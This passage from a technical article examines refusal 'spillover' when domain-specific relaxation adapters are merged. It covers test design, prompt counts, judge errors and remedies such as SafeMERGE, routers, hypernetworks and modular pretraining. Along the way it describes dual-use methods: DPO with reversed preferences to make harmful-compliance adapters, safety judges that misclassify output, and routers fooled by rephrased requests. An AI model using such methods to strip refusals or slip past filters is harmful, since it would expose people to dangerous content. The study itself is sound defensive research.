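The usual advice to keep unsafe models out of a merge doesn't apply here, because every relaxation adapter is deliberately unsafe in one domain. A provider would instead have to check that each adapter is safe outside its target domain. Hammoud and colleagues' remedy would need a similar change. Their harmful questions cover many subjects, so training the merge to reproduce all the refusals would tend to restore refusals in the domains where the adapters are meant to relax them. One could leave out questions from those domains, but the search would still have only one mixing weight per adapter. Lowering the cybersecurity adapter's weight to protect biosecurity refusals would also weaken the cybersecurity access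 it is meant to provide.

The size of the losses doesn't generalize to merges of domain-specific adapters either. An uncensored model has lost its refusals in every domain, so a merge that contains it inherits a general weakness. These studies mostly report a single safety score across all subjects, which can't show whether refusal fell evenly or only in a few domains. A 30-point rise in harmful compliance after adding such a model therefore can't be used to estimate how much merging a cybersecurity adapter with a hate-speech adapter would lower refusal in biosecurity.

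## How can spillover be measured?

Researchers can measure spillover by giving the same prompts to the base model, to each adapter alone and to the merged model, then comparing how often each one refuses in each domain. To distinguish excess spillover from chance, they need more prompts per domain than most refusal benchmarks offer, several training runs of each adapter, and control adapters that Tan and colleagues' merging experiments lacked. Most of these methods have already been used, though usually to study something other than merged refusals.

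### Which models to run

Suppose again that adapter A relaxes cybersecurity and adapter B relaxes hate speech. The test would include these models:

| Model | What it helps to identify |
|---|---|
| Base model, run twice | Chance differences between runs |
| A alone and B alone | Spillover that exists before the merge |
| A and B merged | Total spillover, and the excess over A and B |
| A merged with a random update as large as B | Damage from any disturbance of that size |
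| A merged with an adapter trained on harmless data | Damage from ordinary fine-tuning |
| One adapter trained on both domains | The effect of relaxing both domains without a merge |
| A and B merged at several strengths | Low spillover that comes only from weak adapters |

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls the comparison of two runs of the same model a null test. The difference should be close to zero, and any remaining difference shows how large a change chance alone can produce. Kaplan also fine-tuned models on known shares of harmful advice to check that the method could detect changes of known strength. A laboratory could check a spillover test in the same way, by adding a few answered biosecurity prompts to adapter B's training data and seeing whether the test detects the resulting spillover.

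One can make the random update by filling B's thin matrices with random numbers and rescaling their product in each layer to the size of B's own correction. This is a weak control because training tends to align an adapter with directions that real activations use, so a random update of the same size will usually shift the activations less. If it lowers refusal anyway, the model's refusals are fragile, but one learns little about merging if it doesn't.

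The choice of training data for the harmless adapter matters. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on general instructions that included no safety questions, and it became much more willing to answer harmful requests. The effect was far smaller when they trained the model on its own answers to the same instructions. New content therefore seems to cause most of the increase, and a laboratory could use both kinds of data to separate the effect of new content from that of the training process itself.

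The adapter for both domains should be trained on the same prompts as A and B combined. If A and B each have rank 8, this adapter should have rank 16, because the sum of two rank-8 updates can have rank 16.

The sweep can combine the two adapters at strengths of 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1 each, which gives 25 models, including the base model and each adapter alone at every strength. Plotting refusal outside the targets against refusal inside them then shows whether a weaker merge preserves refusals on biosecurity or just fails to remove those on cybersecurity. Strength can make a large difference. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) added four ordinary adapters to Llama 3.1 8B, and its score on school mathematics fell from 70.7% to 60.3% at full strength but only to 70.5% at half strength.

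A laboratory that picks the strength with the least spillover on its test prompts will underestimate spillover on new ones. Aharon and colleagues avoid this by choosing settings on problems separate from the 1,319 they use for the final score.

The results belong in a table with a row for each model and a column for each domain, because an average across domains can hide a loss in one of them. In a preliminary run, Kaplan saw clear shifts in two kinds of behaviour, but the overall score across all seven didn't change.

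### Sampling combinations

Ten adapters allow 1,024 combinations, but testing them all may be unnecessary. If adapters interact only in pairs, 56 numbers are enough to calculate every combination's refusal margin in a given domain: one for the base model, ten for the adapters' separate effects and 45 for the pairs. The laboratory can find these numbers by testing the base model, each adapter alone and each pair. It can then predict the margins of some larger merges and measure them. A clear mismatch would mean that three or more adapters interact in a way that can't be predicted from the pairs.

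Some of these larger merges should combine neighbouring domains, where failures seem most likely. Others should be chosen at random, because only a random sample shows how common failures are. If 59 randomly chosen combinations all pass, the laboratory can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of combinations would fail, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. An untested combination could still fail, so a provider should test each one before offering it to a customer.

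With 600 prompts in each of ten domains, 56 models would produce 336,000 answers. This is manageable, since *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports results on more than 7.1 million.

### Which prompts to use

Each domain needs some test prompts that the base model refuses by a wide margin and some that are borderline. The model's responses to borderline prompts will usually change first, so a test without them could miss an early weakening of refusals, but a test that used only borderline prompts would exaggerate it.

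Prompts that fall between neighbouring domains need a rule set in advance. A question about a bacterial toxin may belong to both chemistry and biosecurity, and the simplest policy is to answer only users with access to both. Kaplan reviewed questions before use to make sure that no reasonable reviewer would dispute the right answer and that, where authority mattered, the prompt made clear who had it.

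A refusal boundary can also fall within a single domain. Tan and colleagues used the CoSApien benchmark, in which a game developer may ask for dialogue that insults a nationality but not a religion. With their adapter for this role, Llama 2 handled 88% of permitted requests correctly, up from 46%, while correct refusals of forbidden ones fell only from 97.9% to 95.8%. A merge could be tested on similar sets of permitted and forbidden requests.

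At least one close domain and one distant domain should be kept out of every adapter's training data, including the examples of what to leave alone. When Tan and colleagues tested omitted domains, they found leaks mainly in the close ones.

The test also needs harmless prompts that look harmful, such as asking how to kill a frozen computer program, because some merges make models refuse more often. XSTest has 250 such prompts and 200 contrasting unsafe ones. OR-Bench has about 80,000 of the harmless kind in ten categories.

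For harmful prompts, several benchmarks in current use have fairly fine categories. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes two of those below, HEx-PHI and JailbreakBench.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Categories | Average per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 44 | 10 |
| BeaverTails-Eval | 700 | 14 | 50 |
| HEx-PHI | 330 | 11 | 30 |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 10 | 10 |

Finer categories leave fewer prompts in each, so a laboratory will have to combine categories or write more prompts.

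The wording of test prompts can also hide spillover. *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that the widely used AdvBench and HarmBench sets overuse phrases that make harmful intent obvious, such as "commit identity theft". An adapter could learn to recognise these phrases and appear precise on a test that contains them, but leak on requests worded more naturally. Tan and colleagues drew on both sets, among others, but say they avoided words that would identify a single domain.

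After fine-tuning, a model can also look safer on one benchmark and less safe on another. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics. The model then gave fewer harmful answers than before on SORRY-Bench, but more on harmful prompts from BeaverTails. Using two sources of prompts in each domain would show whether a measured spillover depends on the source.

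### What counts as a refusal?

Tan and colleagues' keyword detection is cheap and gives the same result every time, but it misjudges evasions and partial help.

A second language model can judge the answers instead. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a judge label each response as full, partial or no compliance based on the help it gave, because models sometimes say they refuse and then help anyway. The judge matched the human label on 95 of 100 responses. Across 16 models, 17% of responses complied fully and 4% partially, so counting partial answers as refusals or as compliance can change a refusal rate by several points.

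LLM judges are more reliable in some domains than in others. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found them better at recognising violence than unsafe financial advice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's answers do worse on another's.

Some judging errors cancel out. Suppose a judge mistakes a share f of answers for refusals and a share g of refusals for answers. If R is the true refusal rate, the measured rate is

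f + (1 − f − g)R

The excess adds two rates and subtracts two others, so the constant term f cancels and the true excess shrinks by the factor 1 − f − g. With 5% errors each way, a true excess of ten points is measured as nine. This factor applies only if the error rates are the same for all four models, which may not hold if merging changes how the model words its replies. People should check a sample of answers from each model, not just the base.

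Telling the judge which domains are open is risky. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety unlike their own. It is safer to ask the judge only whether the model delivered what the user requested, and to apply the access rules afterwards.

The denominator of the refusal rate also has to include every prompt. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) reports that 77.7% of a large Qwen model's safe responses on sexual and vulgar content contain refusal phrases. That figure excludes unsafe responses, so a merged model could produce many more of them without changing it.

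### Margins and useful answers

When a model refuses almost everything, a large weakening barely changes its refusal rate. If the margin on every prompt falls from 6 to 4 on the logistic scale used earlier, the probability of refusal falls from 99.8% to 98.2%, or about three fewer refusals per 200 prompts. Measuring the margin directly would show that it fell by a third.

For open models, one can compute a margin from the probabilities of the first token. Tan and colleagues' initial refusal probability sums the probabilities of typical refusal words there. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) instead adds "Should you comply?" to each request and measures how strongly the model leans towards one decision. Margins should only supplement full answers, because a model's answer to that question may differ from what it does, and a response can begin with a refusal and go on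 to help.

Tests can miss a change in a model's behaviour when the model reasons before answering. Kaplan fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning on, the model looked no worse than one trained only on correct advice until more than three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. The models Tan and colleagues merged answer without a separate reasoning phase, so anyone who repeats their test on a reasoning model should run it with reasoning on and with it off.

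A response that isn't a refusal may still be useless. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made some adapters so damaging that the model only repeated words. A small version of Llama Guard classed 99.4% of these responses as unsafe, while GPT-4o rated none of the 300 it checked as harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found the same problem with single-letter responses in their fine-tuning study. They recommend always measuring perplexity, a score of how unlikely a text is according to another language model. Perplexity rises when output becomes incoherent.

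Questions with known answers are a better check in expert domains. A loss of refusal on WMDP matters more if correct answers also rise, as they did on biosecurity with Tan and colleagues' chemistry adapter. Correctness also shows whether the authorised user got anything useful.

### How many prompts?

Suppose all four refusal rates are near 0.9 and each model answers its own separate set of n prompts. Each measured rate has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1/n. The excess combines four independent rates, so its variance is

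4 × 0.9 × 0.1/n = 0.36/n

The usual 5% significance test requires a result 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing it (80% power), the true excess must be another 0.84 standard errors away. For an excess of five points, this gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.36/0.05² ≈ 1,130 prompts per domain

Detecting a five-point difference between just two models takes half as many, because only two rates contribute noise.

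Giving all four models the same prompts lowers the number. If ρ is the correlation between any two models' results across prompts, the variance becomes

0.36(1 − ρ)/n

If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, a paired comparison needs about 565 prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons because different models tend to do well or badly on the same questions.

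Comparing results prompt by prompt also helps. If the base and adapter B refuse a prompt but adapter A and the merge do not, that prompt adds nothing to the excess, because only unexpected results count. Suppose the merge unexpectedly loses 7.5% of the refusals and unexpectedly keeps 2.5%. The excess is then five percentage points, the variance per prompt is 0.0975, and about 306 prompts are enough.

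The same formula shows that existing test sets can reliably reveal only large excesses. Tan and colleagues' illegal-activity test appears to have 54 prompts, so the smallest reliably detectable excess is about 23 points if the results are independent and 16 if their correlation is 0.5. With 50 prompts per category, as in BeaverTails-Eval, the figures are 24 and 17. The approximation is crude for a SORRY-Bench category of ten prompts, but only a near-total loss of refusals would be detectable there.

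Paraphrases add less information than new prompts. Kaplan wrote six versions of each of 30 questions and treated the questions as the independent units. If the versions of a question had a correlation of 0.5, the 180 prompts would give about as much information as 51 independent prompts. Miller found that ignoring such grouping can make the standard error three times too small.

Sampling several answers to each prompt removes some of the randomness. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. Using first-token probabilities instead of sampled answers removes this randomness altogether. Miller advises against lowering the model's sampling temperature to reduce it, because that changes the behaviour under study.

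A laboratory also has to decide which population of prompts its error bars describe. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of questions that the benchmark represents. A provider needs the wider kind, since users won't repeat the test prompts. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, suggest statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty along with performance. Such a model could include adapter A, adapter B and their combination as separate effects on the log-odds of refusal, and the combination effect would measure the interaction.

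### Training runs and false alarms

Testing more prompts can't remove the variation between training runs. Fraser and colleagues repeated one recipe with five random seeds, and the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. That nine-point spread is wider than the five-point excess calculated above.

A laboratory should train several A adapters and several B adapters, merge them in pairs and compute the excess for each pair. If the excess has a standard deviation of four points across five separate pairs, the 95% interval extends about five points on either side of the average. Five versions of each adapter can form 25 merges, but these aren't independent because each adapter appears in five of them.

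A large table also produces false alarms. With ten domains, each of the 45 pairs has eight domains that neither adapter targets, which makes 360 tests. If merging had no extra effect, about 18 of them would be significant at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes two standard corrections. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm, while the Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. Under Holm's method, the smallest of the 360 p-values must be below 0.05/360 to count as significant. Detecting a five-point excess at that level takes about 3,100 prompts per domain, instead of 1,130 for a single test at the 5% level.

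These corrections make real spillover easier to miss, which is a problem for a safety test. The Benjamini–Hochberg method suits a first search for suspicious pairs. Before offering a merge, however, the provider should assume there is spillover unless the upper end of the confidence interval is below a limit, such as five points, in every domain. A test too small to give a precise estimate would then fail, even if it detected no spillover. Kaplan uses similar bounds to state how large a change could remain undetected.

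### Checking the adapters first

Aharon and colleagues searched a public model library for adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, and checked 40 for each. An adapter passed if its stated base model matched exactly and it changed that model's weights by more than a negligible amount. Six of the 80 passed (7.5%), all for Llama. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 had a different stated base model and 11 made almost no change to the weights.

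The pass rate shows how easily someone can pick the wrong adapter for a merge. It doesn't mean that 92.5% of public adapters are defective, because an adapter for Mistral v0.2 may work well on v0.2, and the sample came from search results, which favour some adapters over others.

When Aharon and colleagues merged their four sound adapters with one made for Llama 3 instead of 3.1, the score on school mathematics fell from 61.5% to 38.1%. Adding an adapter that barely changed the weights left the score at 61.2%. In a spillover test, the mismatched adapter could look like a severe interaction, while the nearly unchanged one would make the merge look perfectly additive because it does almost nothing.

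A quick trial of the model's behaviour may not reveal that an adapter is being used with the wrong base model. On ten short prompts, a mismatched adapter changed the output about as much as the correctly matched ones did. A laboratory that trains its own adapters can still make this mistake if it updates the base model and keeps the old adapters, so it should store a fingerprint of the base weights with each adapter.

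The audit didn't test safety. As Aharon and colleagues point out, an adapter can pass both checks and still be harmful, so the single-adapter refusal tests are still needed.

### Can the weights predict the result?

Paul tried to predict harmful compliance from the weights alone, using 38 LoRA adapters for Llama 3.2 3B. Ten came from ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. Most of the others were trained with DPO, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another, but with the preferences reversed so that the model learned to favour harmful or unhelpful answers. For each adapter, Paul measured the size of the update in each layer, how evenly it spread over different directions, and how closely its main directions matched those of the ordinary adapters. A simple classifier used these measurements to score how likely the adapter was to be bad.

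Across 24 adapters, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance on HEx-PHI. Adapters trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6% of the requests on average, compared with 11.2% for the ordinary ones.

The correlation is less useful than it sounds because nearly all the scores were close to zero or one, so it mostly reflects the difference between the two groups. The groups also differed in training method, and the classifier may partly have learned to recognise DPO. Adapters trained to prefer unhelpful answers scored as badly as the harmful ones but complied with only 15.3% of requests.

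Within the harmful group, larger updates went with more compliance, with a rank correlation of 0.99. These adapters differed mainly in how long Paul had trained them, so update size probably reflected training time, and it can't show which domain an adapter affects.

The classifier failed on adapters made by a different method, which converts a shift in activations directly into weights. It rated all of them healthier than every DPO adapter, even though they made the model repeat words. That defect makes them a poor test of other methods, but the result gives no reason to trust the score on adapters trained without DPO. Tan and colleagues' adapters also learn a shift in activations, though by gradual training.

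Paul did not test merges or adapters with mixed aims, and reported compliance as a single average over all 11 categories. Ma and colleagues tried to predict compliance under attack from the weights of merged models, but did no better than chance. A more relevant experiment would be to train relaxation adapters for several domains with the same method, predict each pair's excess spillover in every domain, and check the predictions on pairs not used to build the predictor.

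## What keeps boundaries apart, and at what cost?

Several remedies limit spillover, but only one has results on merged relaxation adapters. That remedy is a training penalty, which Tan and colleagues use to stop each adapter from changing activations outside its domain. The evidence for the other remedies comes from different kinds of models, and some would remove the access that a relaxation adapter is meant to give.

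| Remedy | When it acts | Main price | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on off-domain changes | While each adapter trains | Example prompts from every nearby domain | Merged relaxation adapters |
| Orthogonal updates | During training or at the merge | Little protection for domains outside the merge | Classification, image generation |
| Limit on the merged update's size | At the merge | Weaker effects in the target domains | Merged adapters that add refusals |
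| Blending in safety-trained weights | After training | May undo the relaxation | Models trained for maths, medicine and finance |
| One adapter at a time | At each request | Router errors, requests that span domains | Adapters for ordinary skills |
| One adapter generated per combination | When a user needs it | A generator trained in advance | Small reasoning models |
| Removable modules | During pretraining | Training a model from scratch | Models without refusal training |

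### Repairing the weights afterwards

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues wanted to restore refusals that a model loses when someone fine-tunes it on harmless data. Their method, which Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) describe in *SafeMERGE*, looks for layers where the fine-tuning departed from the model's safety training. For each layer, they subtract the weights of the pretrained model from those of the chat model made from it. The difference V shows what the chat training changed. They then compare the fine-tuned update ΔW with its projection onto V:

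ρ = cos(ΔW, VVᵀΔW)

If a layer's ρ is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, the method replaces the layer's update ΔW with a blend, αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_safe, where α is typically 0.7 or 0.8. ΔW_safe comes from a separate adapter trained to answer harmful prompts safely.

The table shows results for three models fine-tuned on school mathematics. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of harmful answers on one set of test prompts, and the last three give the percentage of mathematics problems solved.

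| Model | Harmful, original | Harmful, fine-tuned | Harmful, repaired | Maths, original | Maths, fine-tuned | Maths, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 22.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 | 73.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 | 58.4 | 70.1 | 72.9 |

The repair takes little extra work. It changed roughly half of the adapted matrices and needs no further training once the safety adapter exists. One safety adapter also works for every fine-tune of the same base model.

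Two of the repaired models gave fewer harmful answers than the original chat models did. That is welcome in a mathematics tutor, but the method is a poor fit for authorised relaxation. The safety adapter was trained on harmful requests in general, so blending it into a cybersecurity adapter would tend to bring back cybersecurity refusals along with biosecurity ones. Djuhera and colleagues leave domain-specific safety adapters to future work.

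The test for unsafe layers also doesn't account for the sign of the update. SafeMERGE interprets a low ρ to mean that the update is perpendicular or opposed to the safety training. But if ΔW changes sign, its projection does too, and ρ stays the same. An update that reverses the safety training therefore gets the same score as one that strengthens it. In the earlier two-adapter example, each update had the form uvᵀ, where u lies along the refusal direction and v is the input direction that triggers the push. If u is also the main output direction of V, then ρ is close to 1, and SafeMERGE would leave the adapter and its leaks unchanged.

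Ma and colleagues take the opposite approach and remove the part of an update that lies inside the safety subspace. Besides restoring the refusals of the uncensored Qwen merge described earlier, this kept its mathematics score at 80% and cut the success rate of one adaptive attack from 54% to 36%. For a relaxation adapter, such a clean repair would be a failure, because

(I − uuᵀ)uvᵀ = 0

The projection removes the push towards answering for every prompt, including the cybersecurity prompts that the user is allowed to ask.

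A repair that preserves the relaxation would have to act on the adapter's inputs instead. Let the columns of Q be an orthonormal basis for the span of the activations of biosecurity prompts. The update uvᵀ(I − QQᵀ) then does nothing on those prompts but keeps its effect on any part of a cybersecurity prompt's activations that lies outside that span. It loses its effect on whatever the two domains share, which could be a lot for a pair like chemistry and biosecurity.

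MergeAlign adds safety to a specialist model by summing two task vectors, as Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025) propose in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*:

θ = θ_pretrained + τ_specialist + τ_alignment

With medical and financial versions of Llama 3 8B, the merged model was about as safe as the ordinary chat model and lost little specialist skill. Averaging all the weights along an arc instead produced models about 10% less safe. Thakkar and colleagues also tried the sum on two Qwen 2.5 specialists. The coding model became safer and lost little coding skill, but the mathematics model became less safe and worse at mathematics.

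This formula changes nothing for relaxation adapters. They start from a chat model whose weights already include τ_alignment, so adding the adapter gives the same sum. A provider could raise the coefficient on τ_alignment above 1, but that would probably strengthen refusals in the open domains too.

A single correction may not even suit every ordinary adapter. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) compared adapters trained with and without safety examples in eight professional fields, such as medicine and law. The changes that made each adapter safe were nearly perpendicular to one another. This is weak evidence by itself, because even adapters that learn the same thing can have nearly perpendicular weights. Stronger evidence comes from a network trained to translate unsafe adapters into safe ones, which cut the average success rate of harmful prompts from 70% to 13%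 while the adapters kept 88% of their specialist knowledge.

The translator works on adapters it has never seen, but it first needs training on many pairs of safe and unsafe adapters for each base model. Those pairs teach it to restore refusals in general. In principle, one could instead train it on pairs of leaky and well-contained relaxation adapters. A related method, CSULoRA, shrinks the part of an adapter that conflicts with safety training. It depends on a fixed subspace, which *CSULoRA* (2026) acknowledges may be noisy or mixed up with changes unrelated to safety.

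### Using one adapter at a time

Adapters can't interact if a provider never merges them. Each one still causes its own spillover, but the losses don't combine on a single request. When the disinformation and sexual content adapters were merged in Llama 3.1, the model refused 68.9% of hate prompts, compared with over 90% with either adapter alone.

A user with access to both adapters could try each hate prompt twice, once with each adapter. Even if the two adapters unlocked entirely different prompts, the user would get answers to at most 9.4% + 8.5% = 17.9% of them. Loading one adapter at a time therefore guarantees that at least 82.1% of the prompts are refused both times, at least for a fixed set of prompts that the model answers the same way every time. Addition predicts the same 82.1% refusal rate for the merge, but merging doesn't guarantee it.

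Tan and colleagues intend providers to keep the adapters on their own servers and load them according to the user's verified permissions. This requires no router if the user has one open domain, but if the user has two, something must choose between the adapters for each request.

The choice can also include the unmodified model, which would remove much of the spillover from single adapters. If a router sent 95% of biosecurity questions to the unmodified Llama 3.1 and only 5% to the version with the chemistry adapter, the overall refusal rate would be

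0.95 × 93.3% + 0.05 × 75.2% = 92.4%

Routers can be very accurate on easy requests. *Adaptive Minds* (2025) reports that its router picked the right specialist adapter for 59 of 60 handwritten queries. On existing test sets whose queries contained clear cues, such as the word "redact", it was right 93% to 97% of the time. The remaining errors included queries sent to a similar but wrong specialist. This is the worst kind of error for refusals because adapters leak most between neighbouring domains.

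These figures also come from users who were not trying to fool the router. Someone seeking biosecurity information could phrase a question as chemistry, and new kinds of request may be hard to route even without deception. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) tested routers that choose among whole models to reduce harmful answers. For requests from categories left out of training, the routers reduced harm by only 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points compared with always using the model that had done best in training. In most cases, they sent every request to that model.

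*SEQR* (2025) describes routing methods that need no training and pick the adapter with the largest effect on the activations. This makes sense for adapters that teach skills, but it could fail for relaxation adapters. On a biosecurity prompt that no adapter should affect, such a method would select whichever one affects it most. It would need to use the unmodified model when no adapter's effect exceeds a set minimum.

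A learned router can also fail by choosing the same adapters regardless of domain. In *Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures* (2026), a router that activated four of 16 adapters at a time came to choose the same four for biology, code, science and general text. If that happened with relaxation adapters, the provider would unintentionally be running a permanent merge of four domains.

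Choosing an adapter for each request takes little computation with ten domains. The computation matters more with large collections, since the simplest methods compare each request with every adapter. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) reduces it by comparing requests with a smaller number of representative tasks.

A better router helps less when a request spans two domains. If a user with access to both cybersecurity and chemistry asks about hacking a chemical plant, the model may refuse because of the chemistry when only the cybersecurity adapter is active, and because of the hacking when only the chemistry adapter is. Activating both adapters amounts to merging them. The provider could split the question into parts, but the answer may depend on how the parts fit together. A long conversation that moves from one subject to the other raises the same problem.

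Another option is to let a secret key in the user's request select the adapter, as in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026). (This system, LOCKET, is unrelated to the Locket of He and colleagues.) The system doesn't have to guess the request's subject, but anyone who steals a key gets full access. The key also controls only which adapter runs, so a chemistry adapter that leaks biosecurity answers would still leak them to every user with a valid key.

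### Training an adapter for each combination

A provider could also train one adapter on all the domains that a user may access. The training penalty would then apply to the combined effect on biosecurity prompts. In a merge, each adapter's shift on those prompts may be acceptably small on its own, but training never penalises the sum of the shifts.

Training an adapter for every combination of domains looks feasible for ten domains, although Tan and colleagues call it impractical. By their timings, each adapter takes 264 seconds to train on Llama 3.1 8B, so all 1,023 combinations would take about 75 hours on one graphics card, compared with 44 minutes for ten single-domain adapters. Twenty domains would take almost nine years, but a provider could wait to train each combination until a customer needed it.

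The estimate leaves out the preliminary run that finds the hardest prompts, and combinations with more training data would take longer. Testing would probably take more resources than training. For merged adapters, results from single adapters and pairs may help predict the results of larger combinations, but this doesn't work for separately trained adapters. It is also unknown whether a jointly trained relaxation adapter would spill over less than a merge.

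Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, avoid separate training runs by using a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. It takes descriptions of safety policies, such as rules on privacy or misinformation, and generates a single LoRA adapter covering whichever policies are switched on. To train it, they collected a reasoning model's answers with and without policies in the prompt. The hypernetwork then learned to produce adapters that reproduce those answers without the policies in the prompt.

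They tested it on pairs of policies that the training data never switched off together. The table shows how much less often, in per cent, the model's reasoning referred to each policy. The first figure in each cell is for a model with 7 billion weights and the second is for one with 1.5 billion. A negative figure means the model referred to the policy more often.

| Policies switched off | Misinformation | Privacy | Sexual content |
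|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and privacy | 77 / 67 | 52 / 51 | −3 / 13 |
| Misinformation and sexual content | 71 / 61 | −6 / −11 | 36 / 42 |
| Privacy and sexual content | −34 / 20 | 54 / 56 | 31 / 46 |

References to the two disabled policies fell every time, so the generator handled new pairs. References to the third policy should have stayed the same, but the results were mixed. In the larger model, their average absolute change was about 14%. Models fine-tuned separately for each combination did worse, with an average change of about 40%, so separate training doesn't guarantee that a model will keep the boundaries separate either.

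These figures count how often the model mentions a policy in its reasoning, not how often it refuses. When Pathmanathan and Huang switched off the policy on sexual content, the larger model reasoned about it less but still gave safe answers. Answers about physical violence also stayed fairly safe with that policy off. Pathmanathan and Huang attribute this to the original model's training, which had taught it to refuse such requests without reasoning about a policy.

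That would fail someone who needs authorised access, because the model would keep refusing. After the first of two training stages, the larger model still gave safe answers to 90.9% of test prompts with the relevant policy switched off, while the original model gave safe answers to 80.0%. The method therefore seems better at adding refusals than at relaxing those a model already has. Relaxing them would require training examples in which the model answers requests it originally refused.

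The generator saves a lot of storage and computation. A provider keeps one model instead of one for each combination, and the larger model used an average of 577 tokens per request, compared with 2,082 when the policies were written into the prompt. But a single generator produces every adapter, so changing it to improve one combination could alter all the others.

### Removing the capability instead of refusing

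All of these methods leave the model with the dangerous knowledge. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) try to keep that knowledge in separate parts of the network from the start. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each sensitive domain to every MLP layer. The layer's output is

core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + …

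where Eᵢ is the module for domain i and mᵢ is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, but the shared core learns from only some of the batches. Most of the specialist knowledge then ends up in the module, and a provider can remove it by setting mᵢ to zero.

The main GRAM experiment trained a model with 800 million weights on general text and four special domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM matched the results of training a separate model for each set of permissions without the forbidden data. With five sets, the separate models took five times as much computation as GRAM. GRAM increased the number of active weights in the MLP layers by at most 10%.

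Roland and colleagues measure how much knowledge remains in a model by estimating how much training an ordinary model would need to predict the same text equally well. On a set of children's stories, GRAM performed as well on the topics it was meant to retain as an ordinary model with 95% of the full training, compared with 96% for the separate models. The figure for a removed topic, stories about deadlines, was 61%. It was above zero because a model can predict much of any story from general knowledge of language.

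The separation held across models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and removed knowledge became harder to recover as models grew. The researchers tested recovery by fine-tuning each model on about half a million tokens from the forbidden domain. GRAM resisted this about as well as leaving the data out of training, whereas fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of an unlearning method applied after training. GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. With half of the training data unlabelled, GRAM scored 60% on removed domains, where lower is better, compared with 85% for filtering that treated unlabelled data as general text.

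Roland and colleagues also trained a LoRA adapter for each domain on top of a model that had seen only general text. One adapter at a time worked about as well as GRAM. With all four adapters added together, the model did worse in every domain than with the virology adapter alone, whereas switching on all four GRAM modules did not hurt virology. GRAM adds its modules' outputs just as merged adapters do, so addition alone can't explain the interference. During GRAM's training, the core sometimes runs with a random module switched on. This may help it tolerate several at once, but the researchers say they have no clear explanation.

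Removing a capability would limit the damage when refusals fail. The biosecurity answers that leaked through Tan and colleagues' chemistry adapter were mostly correct because the model already had the knowledge. Without a biosecurity module, a model that stopped refusing should have less to reveal. It might still give wrong answers, so removal doesn't replace refusals.

Removal also suits domains that depend on specialist knowledge, such as virology and nuclear physics, better than hate speech, which mostly requires ordinary language that no provider could remove. Chemistry and biosecurity overlap with knowledge that legitimate users need, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible with any method in such cases.

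A provider has to choose the domains before pretraining and can't add GRAM to an existing model. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method with the same limits, in which a secret key rearranges about 5% of the weights to unlock private abilities. The method adds as little as 5% to the cost of pretraining, but the largest model trained in the paper has only 650 million weights.

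GRAM's experiments measured how well models predict text, before any training to follow instructions or refuse requests. Such training could strengthen or weaken the separation. It could also make refusals depend on which modules are active. A relaxation adapter trained with the virology module on might then behave differently when that module is off.
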